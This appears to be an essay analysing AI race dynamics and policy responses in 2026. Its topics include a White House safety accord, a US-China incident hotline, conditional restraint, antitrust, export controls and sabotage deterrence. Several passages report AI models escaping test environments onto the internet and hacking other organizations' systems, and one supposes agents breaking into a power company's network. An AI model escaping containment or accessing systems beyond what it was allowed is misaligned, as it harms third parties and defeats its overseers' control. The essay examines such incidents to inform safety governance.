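On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

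- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace for frontier AI in general. The accord deals with much of the first three but leaves out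 the last two.

The accord could still reduce fear if the audits gave each company reliable information about the others. But Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, notes that the accord lets companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. One company's auditor might examine its training plans and another's only its finished models, so two clean reports would mean different things. The auditors also report to the company's own board, and rivals may never see the findings.

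Two of the four layers depend on a company listening to its own staff. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A rival that read the story would want more than a promise of internal controls.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Mascellino notes that the text allows for later laws. Trump opposes new AI safety laws for now, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, says agreement in Congress has been "elusive".

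### Incident reports and the hotline

In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can stop a mistaken fear of attack from starting a conflict. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials might think the United States had attacked, and retaliate. A quick call about the accident would give them another explanation and some time to check it, though it wouldn't prove anything.

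AI accidents are a realistic danger. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got onto the internet from a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. A hotline between the two governments would help much less with the fear of falling behind than with accidents, because neither government would learn from it how fast the other is developing AI.

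Incident reports can also change how dangerous developers think AI is. If one developer hides an accident, its rival may keep racing because it thinks the risk is low. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published eight days before the accord, calls for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents so that developers and governments can act together. The same document lists building an automated AI researcher as part of the company's first goal, and that could easily alarm a rival more than shared standards would reassure it.

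The two governments may not build much on the hotline soon. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down calls for cooperation despite the progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. There is some public pressure to cooperate. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

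### Promises that depend on a rival

A developer can promise to hold back for as long as its rival does, and to race as soon as it sees the rival racing. This can work even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, provided that it notices in time to catch up. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 5 and racing together is worth −4.5. If the chance of being noticed in time is v, a developer that breaks the agreement can expect:

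5(1 − v) − 4.5v

This is negative when v, the chance of being found out, is above 53%, so a developer that expects a higher chance than that should keep the agreement.

Here, making defeat less bad can backfire. If L rises from −10 to −2, racing together is worth −0.7 instead of −4.5, so the threat to race is less frightening and v must be above 88%. If L falls to −50, a v of 18% is enough. Fear of defeat makes it harder to trust a rival in a Stag Hunt, but it can help a conditional promise hold in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A government that wants to soften defeat when the risk is low should therefore also try to shrink the winner's prize, for example by having the winner pay the loser.

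Whether inspectors detect cheating in time depends on how long a cheater would need to build a lead that its rival can't reverse, and how long the rival would need to restart its own program. If the first takes six months and the second takes four, inspectors have two months to notice. A rival that has sent its researchers home and sold its chips needs more warning than one that has only slowed down. This favors pacing over a complete stop, although the ability to restart quickly would also help a developer cheat.

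Conditional promises can stall because everyone may wait for someone else to commit first. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and it still hasn't taken effect. An AI agreement that needed every developer's signature would let any of them block it, including those that wanted the race to continue. An agreement that needed only the three or four leading companies would be easier to start, but those companies would then worry about the developers just behind them.

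A law removes the fear of rivals in the same country, because it binds all of them at the same time. A company that would like to slow down but fears its rivals should welcome such a law. The law can't bind companies abroad, so it would reassure Anthropic about OpenAI, but it wouldn't reassure either of them about DeepSeek.

### Why antitrust law gets in the way

Companies may not be free to make conditional promises to each other. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements leave customers with higher prices or worse products. AI companies that cared only about profit might also want to slow down together, because each could spend less on computing and sell its current models for longer without losing customers to the others. A court would therefore have to ask whether companies that agree to slow down are afraid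 of a catastrophe or want easier profits.

On September 18, 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the subscribers treat public support for slower development by the companies' leaders as an illegal agreement among competitors. Publicly supporting the same policy is very different from agreeing to carry it out, but the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to object to any promise to slow down if rivals do.

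Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. They may have meant different kinds of work. A company can write safety cases or invite evaluators in without consulting anyone, but Amodei says some of the coordination that would most slow the pace is legally difficult and needs government support.

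The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, questioned antitrust experts for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could say, for example, that companies may share safety tests and incident reports but not prices or release dates. That would help with verification but wouldn't cover the most important promise, which is to go more slowly. If Congress or a regulator limited the pace of development instead, the antitrust problem would mostly disappear, because companies would be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement.

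### Export controls and keeping a lead

Other policies make one side feel safer by weakening its rival. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and under Amodei's plan it would work with China on AI safety while "holding the line" on these controls. The argument for the controls is that a longer lead gives American companies more time to be careful. Unlike an agreement, the controls also don't need China's consent to take effect.

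The worked example shows why China might see them differently. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and that export controls raise the United States' chance of winning a race between the two from 50% to 80%. A country that races alone still wins. The next table shows how each country's position changes:

| | Value of a race between both | Starts first if it thinks the chance of restraint collapsing is above |
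|---|---|---|
| **Either country, without controls** | −18 | 56% |
| **United States, with controls** | −13.2 | 76% |
| **China, with controls** | −22.8 | 44% |

The controls make the United States more willing to wait and China quicker to start a race, because China would probably lose one that began later. If both governments thought there was a 50% chance that restraint would collapse, the controls would lead China to start a race that neither would otherwise start. Roussel and colleagues' model has the same pattern.

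Once a race is under way, however, export controls reduce China's matching incentive from 8 to 3.2, because joining a race it will probably lose is worth less. The controls could therefore discourage China from following an American program that has already started, while giving it more reason to move first if nobody has. They may also make China too slow to win even if it races alone, as their supporters hope, in which case it would have little reason to start.

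China can't tell from the chip controls alone whether the United States wants a lead so that it can be careful or so that it can dominate, because either motive would lead it to restrict the same chips. The United States could make its motive clearer by offering to relax some controls in return for inspections. A country that wanted only to stay ahead would be unlikely to make that offer. But the United States would have to release the chips gradually, since they would leave China more capable if it later expelled the inspectors.

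### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centers.

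Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that major powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They want governments to make the arrangement more stable by saying clearly which actions they would respond to and how, and by building data centers away from cities.

Deterrence can reduce both the expected gain from racing and the fear of a rival. Suppose that at a 5% risk of catastrophe, a state that races alone has a 60% chance of being sabotaged, which would leave it with a payoff of −5 and its rival unharmed. The expected payoff from racing alone falls from 5 to −1, so the state no longer gains by starting. Its rival's expected payoff from holding back rises from −14 to −5.6, because sabotage may stop the state that races. A state that trusts its ability to stop a rival doesn't need to match everything the rival builds.

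But the threat works only if states can tell what they are responding to. A state that misjudged its rival's AI, as American agencies misjudged Soviet missiles, might bomb a harmless data center. Waiting for clear evidence is also risky, since it might arrive only after the rival's AI could defend itself.

States would also try to escape the threat of sabotage. They might put their data centers underground, spread training across many sites or hurry through the period in which they were vulnerable, and each of these would make their programs harder to inspect. Preparing to sabotage a rival requires spies and cyberweapons inside its AI companies, and the rival would have trouble telling these preparations from an attempt to steal its models and win the race. Deterrence and verification can therefore interfere with each other unless the two sides agree on what each may watch.

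### Whether racing makes a country safer

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman draw a different lesson from the danger of sabotage, arguing that an American race becomes more dangerous as the case for it gets stronger. The usual case is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If China believes that too, it has a strong reason to stop the United States from getting there, perhaps by going to war. They add that winning could give a few officials or executives enough power to undermine American democracy, which is part of what the race was meant to protect.

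Their argument is strongest against a public national project, which a rival would know about in advance. It is weaker if each government expects the other's companies to improve their products gradually, because no single improvement would justify a war. If China were going to build superintelligence regardless of what the United States did, holding back would avoid provoking China but would not prevent the outcome Americans fear.

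Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply to that last point by comparing racing with the alternatives rather than with doing nothing. They argue that racing raises the risk of a catastrophe, including nuclear war, and leaves too little time for safety research to be useful. In their view, international cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, could give states most of the security they hope to get from winning, with much less risk and without relying on a rival's good intentions.

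Advocates of racing can answer that these alternatives hardly exist yet. The United States and China have the beginnings of a hotline, but neither can inspect the other's data centers. A government deciding today might reasonably put more weight on its own lead than on an agreement that nobody has negotiated. But racing makes that agreement harder to reach, because each American program that aims to win gives China more reason to expect a race and to join it.
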